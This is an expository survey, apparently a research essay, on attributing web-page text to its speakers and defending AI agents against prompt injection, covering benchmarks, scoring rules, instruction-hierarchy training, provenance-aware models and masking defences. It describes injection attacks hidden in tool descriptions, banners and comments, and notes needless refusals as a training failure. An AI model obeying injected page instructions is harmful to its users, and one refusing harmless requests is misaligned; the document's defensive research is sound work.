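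The journalists were judging answers about news that their own employers cover. They were well placed to notice errors, but they also had an interest in how assistants treat their work. The BBC's results suggest improvement over an earlier round with questions from December 2024. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that significantly confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The two rounds used different versions of the assistants, and the samples were small, at 362 and 237 answers. In the first round, according to Nieman Lab, 13% of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. This can't be compared with the 12% in the second round, which is a share of answers rather than quotations. The BBC and the EBU appear not to have published a later round.

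*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in CJR, tested whether AI search tools can identify the article an excerpt comes from. In early 2025, researchers gave eight tools excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original among its first three results, but together the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

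Some of the errors resemble what could happen with the *Gazette*'s article. In three of ten queries about the *Texas Tribune*, Perplexity Pro cited copies on other sites. In the chain notation, such an answer identifies the site that presents the words but not the newspaper they came from. The toolkit BBC/EBU published with their study has a separate category for this mistake.

The tools also rarely indicated that they didn't have the answer. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer, but Copilot declined more queries than it answered. CJR acknowledges that people seldom use search tools this way and that the researchers ran each query only once.

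Both studies tested products that are now well over a year old, and newer ones get many more facts right. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day, in six languages, over two weeks in February 2026. Four of the chatbots answered more than 90% correctly, though even the best scored 11 to 13 points lower without answer options. More than 70% of the errors happened because a chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one, and chatbots that found the right article usually answered correctly. This is encouraging, but most of the questions could depend on a number, place or date, and there is no separate score for questions that depend on who said something.

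Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested a task closer to reading a page. They used the summary features in Chrome, Edge and Comet to summarize 13,777 news articles. A language model then split each of the 41,331 summaries into sentences and compared them with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the remaining 14.7% could not be verified from it. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3%, and Chrome had the lowest, at 76.6%.

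These categories don't distinguish a wrong speaker from a wrong date, and they could fail to catch attribution drift. If a summary of the example article stated as fact that the old joints had worn through, the grading model might count the sentence as supported because the words are in the article, even though only the engineer makes that claim.

### Scoring a whole page

A test of whole pages needs several scores, because a system can do well at one part of the task and badly at another. The following five use the speaker chains defined earlier:

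- Span F1 measures whether the system divided the page correctly. If the correct answer has *g* spans, the system returns *s*, and *m* of them match exactly, then span F1 is 2*m* / (*g* + *s*).
- Speaker accuracy is the share of the *g* correct spans for which the system finds the right boundaries and the right last entry in the chain, which is the party whose words they are.
- Full-chain accuracy is the same share, but every entry in the chain has to be right and in the right order.
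- Calibration compares the system's confidence with its results. Of all the chains to which it gives a confidence of 90%, about nine in ten should be right.
- Abstention measures how the system uses "unknown": how often it gives this answer, and whether the evidence on the page justified it.

Suppose a model receives the example page and the record of the advertiser's script, which together give it enough evidence to attribute every span except span 7. The correct answer has nine spans because span 6, Dana's comment, contains two. The model returns eight because it treats the whole comment as one span.

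| Span | Correct chain | Model's chain | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the menu | site | site | 0.99 | Right |
| 2, the notice | site | site | 0.95 | Right |
| 3, the reporter's sentence | site, *Gazette*, reporter | site, *Gazette*, reporter | 0.95 | Right |
| 4, the engineer's words | site, *Gazette*, reporter, engineer | site, engineer | 0.85 | Speaker right, chain wrong |
| 5, the sponsored paragraph | site, advertiser | site, unknown | none | Abstained |
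| 6, the words Dana quotes | site, Dana, reporter | site, Dana, for the whole comment | 0.90 | Boundaries wrong |
| 6, Dana's own words | site, Dana | (part of the same span) | | Boundaries wrong |
| 7, the reply | site, unknown | site, reporter | 0.70 | Speaker wrong |
| 8, "Top comment" | site | site | 0.96 | Right |

Seven spans have the right boundaries, so span F1 is 2 × 7 / (9 + 8), or 0.82. Five of those seven also have the right speaker, so speaker accuracy is 5 / 9, or 56%. Only four have the right chain, so full-chain accuracy is 4 / 9, or 44%. A program that received the correct boundaries and answered "site" every time would get three of the nine chains right, or 33%, which is only one fewer than the model.

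If speaker accuracy covered only the seven spans with the right boundaries, it would be 5/7, or 71%, and a system could raise its score by finding only the easy spans. Accuracy could also be measured by word. With the word counts assumed earlier for the example page, the model assigns 86 of 136 words to the right speaker, or 63%. This gives the model credit for the 20 of Dana's own words that it attributed correctly, but it makes long paragraphs count for much more than a short label or a nine-word reply that changes the date.

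Calibration applies to the seven chains that name a speaker. The model's average confidence in them is 90%, but only four (57%) are right. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is 0.29, and lower is better. A model that gave every chain a confidence of 57% would score better, at 0.24. Seven chains are far too few to judge a real system, which would need a test on many pages.

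The model abstained once, on span 5, where the record of the script would have given it the answer. It should have abstained on span 7, but it relied on the writer's claim. Both mistakes lower plain accuracy equally, although leaving a span unattributed does less harm than giving a stranger the reporter's authority. Scoring by plain accuracy also encourages guessing, because a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. BBC/EBU mention OpenAI research that identifies this kind of incentive as the reason assistants are reluctant to express doubt.

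A scoring rule can remove the incentive by giving 1 point for a right chain, 0 for an unnecessary "unknown" and −*k* for a wrong chain. Naming a speaker then pays off only if the model's confidence *p* satisfies

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

With *k* = 3, the threshold is 75%. The model gets 4 points for its correct chains and loses 9 for its three wrong ones, so it scores −5. If it had returned "unknown" whenever its confidence was below 75%, it would have done so for span 7, where that is the right answer, and scored −1. It would still have lost points on spans 4 and 6, where it was confident and wrong.

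### The swap test

None of these scores shows how a model reached its answers. On most pages, articles read like journalism, comments are informal and advertisements praise something. A model could therefore score well by judging each passage from its wording, and it would fail as soon as someone wrote a comment in a reporter's style. A swap test exposes this by moving the same words to different places on the page:

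1. Write three sentences, A, B and C, that could plausibly appear anywhere on the page, such as "The bridge will have two lanes." They should contain no names or claims about who wrote them.
2. Make three copies of the page that differ only in where these sentences appear.
3. Ask the model for the speaker chain of each sentence on each copy.

| Copy | In the article | In Dana's comment | In the advertisement |
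|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 3 | B | C | A |

The right chain for sentence A is (site, *Gazette*, reporter) on the first copy, (site, Dana) on the second and (site, advertiser) on the third. The model passes on a sentence only if it gets all three right. If it relies on wording alone, it gives the same answer each time, so it gets a third of the individual answers right but never passes. If it guesses at random among the three chains, it passes 1 time in 27, or about 4%.

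Each sentence should appear only once per copy. Otherwise the version in the comment might be a quotation from the article, as in span 6, which would change the right chain. The page must also contain some evidence of who wrote the advertisement, such as a visible label or a record of the script. Removing that evidence makes a useful extra test. The right chain then becomes (site, unknown), and a model that still names the advertiser is relying on something other than the page.

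A model could also pass by learning that comments come last, a shortcut like the one Wang and colleagues found. To rule it out, half of the copies should have the comments above the article, with the markup otherwise unchanged. The model should attribute the comment section the same way in either position.

The test can also measure the influence of style. Researchers would rewrite each sentence in the voice of a reporter, a commenter and an advertiser, and put every version in all three places. If the model passes the test on 90% of the neutral sentences but only 60% of the rewritten ones, the 30-point difference shows how far style can override the page's structure.

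Span 7, "I wrote this article, the date is 14 May", is probably the hardest sentence to swap. It should be attributed to the reporter when it appears in the body of the article, but its speaker is unknown when it appears in the reply.

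## Training models to use source labels

A developer could attach the right speaker to every span of a page and still get wrong answers, because the model may not use the labels. To benefit from them, a model has to do three things:

- **Recover the label.** If the harness supplies a label, the model only has to read it. Otherwise it has to infer the speaker from the page.
- **Keep the label while reasoning.** A model may begin by noting that an unknown commenter wrote "the date is 14 May" and, a few hundred words later, treat 14 May as the reporter's correction.
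- **Act on the label.** The model should ignore an order in Dana's comment, and it should name Dana when it repeats Dana's opinion.

Most training research concerns acting on the label, and in particular whether the model obeys the wrong party.

### Labels without training

The easiest approach is to show labels to an existing model. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools, such as a checkout function, for agents to call. Its software labels each tool as trusted, needing attention or untrusted. The test attacks were in a tool's description or in the text a tool returned.

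| Location of the attack | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 69 of 80 | 71 of 80 |
| Returned text | 42 of 80 | 38 of 80 |

The labels had almost no effect, but the model didn't necessarily ignore them. The attacker's script had the same origin as the site's own scripts, so it qualified for the same credential, and the software marked its tools as trusted. The label on returned text was also unreliable, because the software assigned it before the text existed. The experiment therefore shows that wrong labels don't help, but it doesn't show what a model does with correct ones. The role probes of Ye and colleagues are better evidence on that question. They suggest that models judge the source of text more by its style than by a correct role tag.

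### Training on conflicts between instructions

The main training method uses conversations in which two parties give incompatible instructions, and rewards the model for following the party with the higher rank. OpenAI ranks the system first, then the developer, the user and tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define this instruction hierarchy as a way of narrowing down the acceptable responses. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting from the top. Then

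*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the developer asks for JSON, the user asks for French, and a web page contains an instruction to write plain prose. A response can be both JSON and French, so the model should follow the user's instruction. The response can't also be plain prose, so the model should ignore the page's instruction. Taken literally, this rule of following any compatible instruction would let a page add its own, such as an instruction to mention a discount. The *Model Spec* is stricter because it gives tool output no authority by default.

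OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways this kind of training can go wrong. A model may fail because an instruction is difficult, even though it understood the ranking. If another model grades the responses, its judgements may be wrong. The model in training may also learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious. Guo and colleagues designed their training data, IH-Challenge, to avoid these problems:

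1. Each task has a simple high-ranking instruction, such as to answer only "Yes" or "No", and a short program that checks whether a response follows it.
2. An attacking model drafts a lower-ranking message that conflicts with the instruction. It tries the draft on the current version of the model in training, receives the program's verdict and revises the draft, within a fixed number of attempts.
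3. The model in training answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes the responses that passed more likely.
4. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on these tasks, which raised its average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Human attackers, who earned a bonus for success, succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. But the training also lowered a measure of users' preferences in ordinary use, from 0.46 to 0.40.

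The harmless requests helped prevent needless refusals. When Guo and colleagues left them out, the score for avoiding such refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. A developer who measured only robustness would have chosen this worse model, because its robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7% compared with 94.1%.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a newer method, in which an attacking model, GPT-Red, and a group of defending models train against each other. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. In each scenario, GPT-Red controls only certain material, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The Sol version fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

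TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that attacks arriving through tools and outside content still succeed more often than direct ones. 鲍's report for a Chinese news site, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, shows the same gap in the October 2026 results for GPT-6. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on tests of the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% on indirect prompt injection. The free version, GPT-6 Luna, scored 99.79% and 95.80% on the same tests, so it failed about one indirect test in 24. OpenAI built the attacks in these tests to succeed, so the failure rate on ordinary pages should be much lower.

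The scenarios with a hostile banner resemble the example page, where most of the text is legitimate. But the reward depends only on whether the model resists the attack and finishes its task. A model could earn the reward by ignoring every instruction in tool output, without learning that the banner and the article have different authors.

### Structured queries and preference training

Two methods published in 2025 train models to separate instructions from data. StruQ, short for structured queries, uses reserved markers to separate the developer's instruction from the data. In some of its training examples, the data contains an injected instruction, and the correct response ignores it. SecAlign uses pairs of responses to such examples and trains the model to prefer the response that follows the developer's instruction over the one that follows the injected instruction.

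In both methods, the injected instruction is always in the data section. Sizhe Chen, the first author of both, has since worked on examples in which the same instruction can be right or wrong to follow depending on its role. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) noticed that the conflicts in two existing training sets always involved a constraint, such as the format or length of an answer, and were never between whole tasks. They therefore wrote pairs of text-processing instructions, each of which tells the model to process the message containing the other.

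For instance, the system message might ask for the user's message in capitals, while the user asks for the system message with its words in reverse order. The correct response is the user's request in capitals. If the two operations trade places, the correct response is the user's new request with its words reversed. In general, if the system message *s* asks for operation *T*ₛ and the user message *u* asks for operation *T*ᵤ,

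preferred response = *T*ₛ(*u*), rejected response = *T*ᵤ(*s*).

A program carries out both operations, so no person or model has to judge which response is right. Neither operation is suspicious in itself, so the model can't succeed by learning what attacks look like.

Chen and colleagues trained two models on 9,544 such pairs and tested them on four collections of more realistic tasks. They divided each model's performance with a conflict by its performance without one, so a model that completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% under conflict scores 75%. Training raised this score by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. Average performance on tasks without a conflict changed by less than two points.

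These are large gains from such artificial examples, though Chen and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the trained models. A model could also do well on the examples by using a shortcut, obeying whichever instruction comes first, because system messages normally come before user messages and tool output comes after both. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B learned a similar rule.

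### Adding the source to every token

Role tags and section markers show the source only at the start and end of a message, so a word in the middle of a long page has no mark of its own. Some researchers have therefore changed how the model represents each token.

A language model first converts every token into an embedding. Guo and colleagues explain that instructional segment embeddings, a method from 2024, add a second learned embedding that depends on the token's role. The word "send" then has different representations in the user's message and in a web page. ASIDE, a 2025 design, achieves a similar effect by rotating the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed angle. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter turn changes (2, 1) to (−1, 2), which has the same length but points in a different direction.

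These methods give the model the source of each part of the text but don't determine how the model uses that information. Another design also changes how much the model can use text from each source.

### The Provenance-Aware Transformer

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, describe a model that receives an origin class for every token from the application around it:

| Class | Origin |
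|---|---|
| 0 | The system prompt |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output |
| 2 | The user's input and other content the application trusts |
| 3 | Untrusted content from outside |

The model adds an origin embedding to each token's usual embedding. For token *t*ᵢ with class *r*ᵢ, the input is

*x*ᵢ = *E*(*t*ᵢ) + *α* × *O*(*r*ᵢ),

where *E* and *O* are tables of learned embeddings. The number *α* starts at 0.1 and changes during training. It lets the model strengthen the origin signal, which could otherwise become too weak when the next layer rescales its input.

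The larger change is to attention, the step in which each token takes in information from earlier ones. The model computes a score for each earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token with a higher weight contributes more. Scores normally depend only on the tokens' content and position, but Zhang and colleagues add a term for their origins:

*a*ᵢⱼ = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d* + *b*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ).

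Here *q*ᵢ represents the kind of information relevant to token *i*, *k*ⱼ represents the information available from token *j*, and *d* is the length of these lists. The weight on token *j* is e^*a*ᵢⱼ divided by the sum of the same expression over all the tokens that token *i* can draw on. At the start of the final stage of training, the bias *b* is a large negative number when a token from the model or the user draws on untrusted content, and zero otherwise. The restriction covers the user's tokens because untrusted content could otherwise reach other tokens through them.

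Suppose the model is writing an answer and can draw on three earlier tokens. With invented scores and a bias of −5 for untrusted content, the weights change as follows:

| Earlier token | Usual score | Usual weight | Score with bias | Weight with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the system prompt | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 26.5% |
| From the user's question | 1 | 24.5% | 1 | 72.1% |
| From a web page | 2 | 66.5% | −3 | 1.3% |

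But web pages have far more than one token. If a page had 1,000 tokens, each with a usual score of 2, they would still get 93% of the total weight after a bias of −5. A bias of −15 would reduce their share to about 0.06%. Blocking a long page therefore takes a bias so strong that the model can hardly read the page.

#### Training and results

Zhang and colleagues adapted four existing models in two stages. They first trained each on 105,000 ordinary conversations, exam questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks, so that it could work normally with the new components. During this stage, two extra penalties pushed the system and user embeddings to point in different directions and the system embedding to be longer.

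The second stage used 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contained an injected instruction. The correct response was the same with or without the injection, so the model learned to answer as if the injection weren't there.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B. Of the four attack sets, only SEP resembles the attacks in the training data.

| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
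|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 21.3 | 24.1 | 17.2 |
| SecAlign | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning without origin components | 0.8 | 2.3 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Provenance-Aware Transformer | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Fine-tuning without the origin components did almost as well on familiar attacks, but the components helped on unfamiliar ones. The difference was larger for Mistral-7B, where 17.8% of PI-Attack's injections succeeded without the components and 0.03% with them. Attacks that Zhang and colleagues optimised with full access to the Llama model succeeded less than 2% of the time.

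To measure usefulness, another model compared each adapted model's answers with those of its original version, so a 50% win rate means no change. SmolLM2 won 49.5% of comparisons, Llama 48.8% and Qwen 60.9%, but Mistral won only 42.7%. Without the first training stage, Llama's win rate fell to 28.7%, while its resistance to attacks stayed about the same.

#### What the labels already contain

The near-zero success rates depend on very informative labels. In the training examples, the injected words are in class 3 and the document around them is in class 2, so the labels mark exactly which words the model should disregard. SecAlign and the version without origin components had to identify those words from the text, so the comparison partly measures how much the labels help.

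A real application seldom has it. If the harness puts the whole example page in class 3, the model can't use the reporter's sentence to answer a question about the bridge. If it puts the page in class 2, it gives the sponsored paragraph and the comments the same access as the article. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model also suppresses legitimate class 3 content, and they suggest finer classes. Their usefulness test doesn't measure this loss because it consists of general questions without retrieved pages.

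Zhang and colleagues also set the bias to zero after training but kept the origin embeddings. Between 68% and 90% of attacks on Llama then succeeded, far more than against the original model. They conclude that embeddings alone aren't enough. But the model had trained with the bias blocking the untrusted text, so training put little pressure on it to resist that text by other means. A fairer test would be to train a model with origin embeddings and no bias from the start.

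### Source tags on training data

Developers can also attach sources to the text a model learns from. In metadata conditioning, they put information such as a web address before each document during pretraining, when the model learns to predict ordinary text. The model can then learn how content tends to differ between sites. But an address identifies the site, so all eight spans of the example page would have the same one.

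*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds tags later, during instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. It gives every dataset its own tag and uses two versions of each training example. One is the normal question and answer, and the other begins with a special debugging token and ends with the dataset's tag. The model learns to add the tag only when the debugging token is present.

In a test with five datasets, DebugLM named the correct dataset for about 96% of its responses. A separate small classifier reached 98% to 99%, but DebugLM needs no second model. Mo and colleagues also trained DebugLM to refuse questions related to a dataset when a developer puts that dataset's tag in the prompt. It refused nearly all such questions and almost no others, so a model can learn to act on a source tag as well as produce one.

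DebugLM also worked with 199 tags for individual fictional authors, but this is different from speaker attribution. The tags mark questions *about* the authors, so the model can choose a tag from the topic. They also identify the training data behind the model's own answer, so they could reveal that a model learned a bad habit from a forum dataset, but not that Dana wrote a comment on the page it is processing.

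### Learning who said what in recordings

The closest existing method for training speaker attribution comes from audio. *HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) found that models often guess who is speaking from what the person says and neglect the voice. Its training recordings use a clone of one participant's voice to speak another participant's sentence, so the correct speaker changes while the words and their order stay the same.

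Their model, A2R, first writes a transcript with a speaker tag on each statement and then answers the question. Reinforcement learning rewards both parts:

*R* = *R*(transcript) + *λ*₁ × *R*(answer) + *λ*₂ × *R*(format).

The reward for a transcript depends on whether it attributes the right words to each speaker, has the right number of speakers, and puts their turns in the right order. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ weight the answer and the format.

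In the hardest tests, a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both the original recording and a version with a changed voice. On questions about which statements came from the same person, the original model got 59.5% of the individual recordings right but only 8.6% of the pairs, while A2R got 70.8% of the pairs. Without the changed voices in training, A2R's average over all the paired questions fell from 60.0% to 43.0%. Rewarding only the final answer gave worse results than rewarding the transcript. A2R scored slightly lower than the original model on all eight tests of general speech skills.

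A2R addresses how to recover a source label and keep it, which instruction-hierarchy training largely leaves out. Its success may not fully transfer to text, because a speaker's voice is present throughout a statement, while the evidence of who wrote a comment may be a name several lines away.

### A training recipe for spans

The main gap in all this work is that a whole web page usually gets one label. Instruction-hierarchy training treats the page as tool output, StruQ treats it as data, and the Provenance-Aware Transformer's simplest policy puts it in class 3. Only the Provenance-Aware Transformer could readily accept a different label for each span, because it already labels individual tokens.

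The following recipe is a proposal that combines published parts, and nobody appears to have tested the combination. Its training data would come from five steps:

1. **Record authorship as pages load.** An instrumented browser can record which script created each element. For text from the server, researchers can run their own copies of news sites, shops and forums, where the database shows which account typed what.
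2. **Add forum archives with known authors.** Wikipedia's Talk pages are one example. Researchers would replace each username with an invented one that changes from page to page, so that the model has to use the page and can't memorise people.
3. **Move identical text between positions.** The training pages would be built like those of the swap test, including the copies with comments above the article.
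4. **Create nested quotations.** A program can copy a sentence from the article into a comment and record the chain (site, Dana, reporter). It should sometimes change a date or a word, because real commenters misquote.
5. **Remove evidence.** On some copies, the program would delete a byline, an account name or the record of a script. If nothing else identifies the speaker, the correct last entry in the chain becomes "unknown".

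Each page should appear in several formats, including HTML, the accessibility tree and plain text. The harness would supply correct speaker labels on some pages and omit them on others, so that the model learns to use labels without depending on them.

Training would begin with ordinary tasks and correct chains, since the Provenance-Aware Transformer lost much of its usefulness without a general first stage. Reinforcement learning would follow. As in A2R, the model would list the speakers before answering a question about the page. To keep scoring simple, the program could supply the boundaries of the *n* spans at first. The reward would be

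*R* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n* + *a*.

A span's score *s*ᵢ follows the earlier rule for scoring chains, with *k* = 3, so a correct chain gets 1, an unnecessary "unknown" gets 0 and a wrong chain gets −3. The last term, *a*, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program can check both parts, as in IH-Challenge.

Suppose a page has four spans, including the reply by someone who claims to be the reporter, and the question is which date the reporter gives. Four possible responses would score as follows:

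| Response | Score for the chains | Score for the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chains right, answers 12 May | 4 / 4 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One unnecessary "unknown", answers 12 May | 3 / 4 = 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| All chains right, answers 14 May | 4 / 4 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Credits the reply to the reporter, answers 14 May | (3 − 3) / 4 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third response has the right labels but doesn't use them. The separate reward for the answer trains the model to use the labels after writing them.

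### How the recipe could fail

The recorded author could be wrong. If authorship were taken only from the script record, Dana's comment would be attributed to the site, and a model trained on thousands of such pages would learn the mistake. Text from forum archives can also contain unmarked quotations or a second person's edits. Researchers would need to check a sample by hand and leave out pages whose authors they can't identify.

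The model might also learn to recognise the programs that made the pages, because a sentence moved from an article into a comment can look out of place, and invented usernames may follow a pattern. Lee, Park and colleagues faced the same problem with cloned voices, so they used one voice generator for training and a different one for testing. The equivalent for web pages is to test on sites, templates and page-building software that don't appear in the training data.

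Rewarding abstention can go too far. Suppose half the training spans have no known speaker. A model that always answers "unknown" would average 0.5 points per span. A model that names a speaker every time, and is right for 90% of the spans that have one, would average

0.5 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3) + 0.5 × (−3) = −1.2.

Early in training, always abstaining would therefore be the better strategy, and the model might never learn to do anything else. If only a tenth of the spans had no known speaker, naming someone every time would average 0.24, compared with 0.1 for always abstaining, so researchers could start with few unknown speakers and add more as the model improves. They should also measure unnecessary abstentions separately, for the same reason that IH-Challenge includes harmless requests.

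A model could also learn to attribute text correctly and still obey the wrong person, as agents sometimes do after noticing an injection. Some training tasks should therefore include a comment that conflicts with the user's request, and reward the model for completing the request. An attacker like GPT-Red could write the comment, which would also test whether the model still attributes text correctly when someone is trying to mislead it.

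## Which parts of a page may give instructions

A model that attributes every span correctly still needs a rule for whose instructions to follow. The usual rule is that reading a text gives its author no right to direct the reader. An office assistant who opens a letter demanding payment shows it to the employer, who decides whether to pay. Likewise, if Dana's comment urged readers to email the council, an agent only looking up the bridge's reopening date should not send an email.

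### The confused deputy and the Biba model

Two ideas from the 1970s explain why software needs this rule. One comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, could write debugging output to any file the user named. Tymshare's staff had also given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so it could keep usage statistics there, and that directory held the billing records. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

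The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy instead recommends capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing file.

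A web agent is in the same position as the compiler because it holds the user's logins while it processes other people's text. The user at Tymshare made a normal, permitted request by naming an output file. An attacker may likewise only need to put a value on a web page, such as an email address, which the agent then uses with its user's authority.

The other idea is Ken Biba's integrity model, from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. One example in the report is a critical logistics program that uses a shared subroutine to plan routes. If a less trusted person can alter the subroutine, the program may fail even though nobody has changed the program itself.

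Biba gives every program *s* and every piece of data *o* an integrity level, *I*(*s*) or *I*(*o*). Under the strict policy,

*s* may read *o* only if *I*(*s*) ≤ *I*(*o*), and *s* may change *o* only if *I*(*o*) ≤ *I*(*s*).

The logistics program could therefore use only subroutines at least as trustworthy as itself, and less trusted programs couldn't alter them. Biba also describes two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level falls to the lower of its current level, *I*(*s*), and the level of what it reads, *I*(*o*). Under the ring policy, it may read anything and keep its level, but it has to check for itself that what it reads is sound.

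An ordinary web agent works much like a program under the ring policy, with the language model doing the checking. The strict policy would stop the agent from reading Dana's comment. The low-water mark policy would let the agent read the comment, but it could no longer send emails afterward. MITRE found this policy awkward because a program can lose access to files it needs and must restart to regain it.

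### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says a model should look for instructions only in the document's own rules and in unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. The model should then discard any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one or that a later message at the same rank replaces. Quoted text, images and tool output count only if a higher-ranking instruction gives them authority, so Dana's comment gains no authority when a user pastes it into a message in quotation marks.

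The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, used different ranks, with tools at the bottom, but already required models to treat instructions in tool output as information.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has much the same rule. It uses "principals", in a different sense from Goffman's, to mean the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Documents, search results and tool results are not principals, so Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but decide what to do based on its principals' guidance. Anthropic's text is less procedural than OpenAI's and leaves more to the model's judgement about what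 its principals want.

Under both documents, none of the example page's eight spans has any authority by default. Models don't follow this rule perfectly, so developers also use labels to limit the effect each span can have.

### Restricting what comes back from the page

Untrusted Content Masking applies something close to Biba's strict policy. It replaces each untrusted element with a placeholder, such as "user comment", so the model that plans the agent's actions never reads the text. To get a fact from the comment, the planner sends a question to a quarantined model, which can read the text but can't act. The planner also specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or one item from a fixed list. The program rejects any answer that doesn't match that type.

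For example, the planner could request the date in span 7 and receive "14 May". An instruction in the same comment couldn't reach the planner, because the reply must be a date.

Nikolić and colleagues tested masking on 100 tasks on ten purpose-built websites. Agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, perhaps because the agent had less clutter to deal with. Some tasks on GitLab, such as describing a requested feature, need a free-text answer, which masking releases only after the user approves it. In a separate security test, no attack succeeded when every label was correct.

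The restricted types block orders but don't guarantee that the answers are true. Suppose a user tells an agent to email a cycling club if the reporter has corrected the reopening date. The planner has the quarantined model check whether the comments contain a correction by the reporter. If the model mistakes span 7, a stranger's comment, for that correction, it returns "yes" and the agent emails the stranger's date to the whole club. Seip and colleagues argue that a single bit can therefore be enough to redirect an agent.

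Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They found, for instance, that an attacker who controlled the quarantined model's answers could make an agent choose the wrong item from a list of candidates. They have three replies:

- The quarantined model reads each element in a separate call, so one fake review can't change how it reads the others.
- If an agent is looking for one item and several match, the software can treat this as a sign of tampering.
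- The user can confirm sensitive actions.

The separate calls protect an average over many reviews, but they don't help the cycling club, where one comment decides the matter.

### Checking a value before using it

SA-CUA's answer is to hide even the restricted values from the planner. The agent can include a hidden value in its reply to the user, but to act on it, the agent has to get it through a check that Seip and colleagues call endorsement:

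1. A component that never sees the value works out what it should be. It uses only trusted sources, such as the user's request, the user's contact list or the planner's own knowledge.
2. A program compares the value from the page with this expectation by fixed rules. No language model judges the match.
3. If they match, the planner may read the value and act on it. Otherwise it stays hidden.

Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. The planner can confirm without relying on the post that termcolor does this, so the name passes the check. If an attacker has put a different package in the post, the check fails. The attacker can stop the task this way but can't choose what the agent installs. In the cycling club example, SA-CUA would need another trusted source for the date, such as the council's website.

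The table shows the percentage of tasks that three agents completed with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. CaMeL-CUA is an earlier secure agent that writes its whole plan before it sees the screen.

| Task set | Unprotected agent | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 tasks where the attack poses as a necessary step | 95.4 | 18.5 | 86.2 |
| 78 tasks where the attack substitutes a false value | 53.4 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
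| 99 ordinary tasks from the masking study, no attack | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.5 |

No attack succeeded against SA-CUA or CaMeL-CUA. Against the unprotected agent, 46.2% of the attacks in the first row and 43.6% of those in the second succeeded at least once in three attempts.

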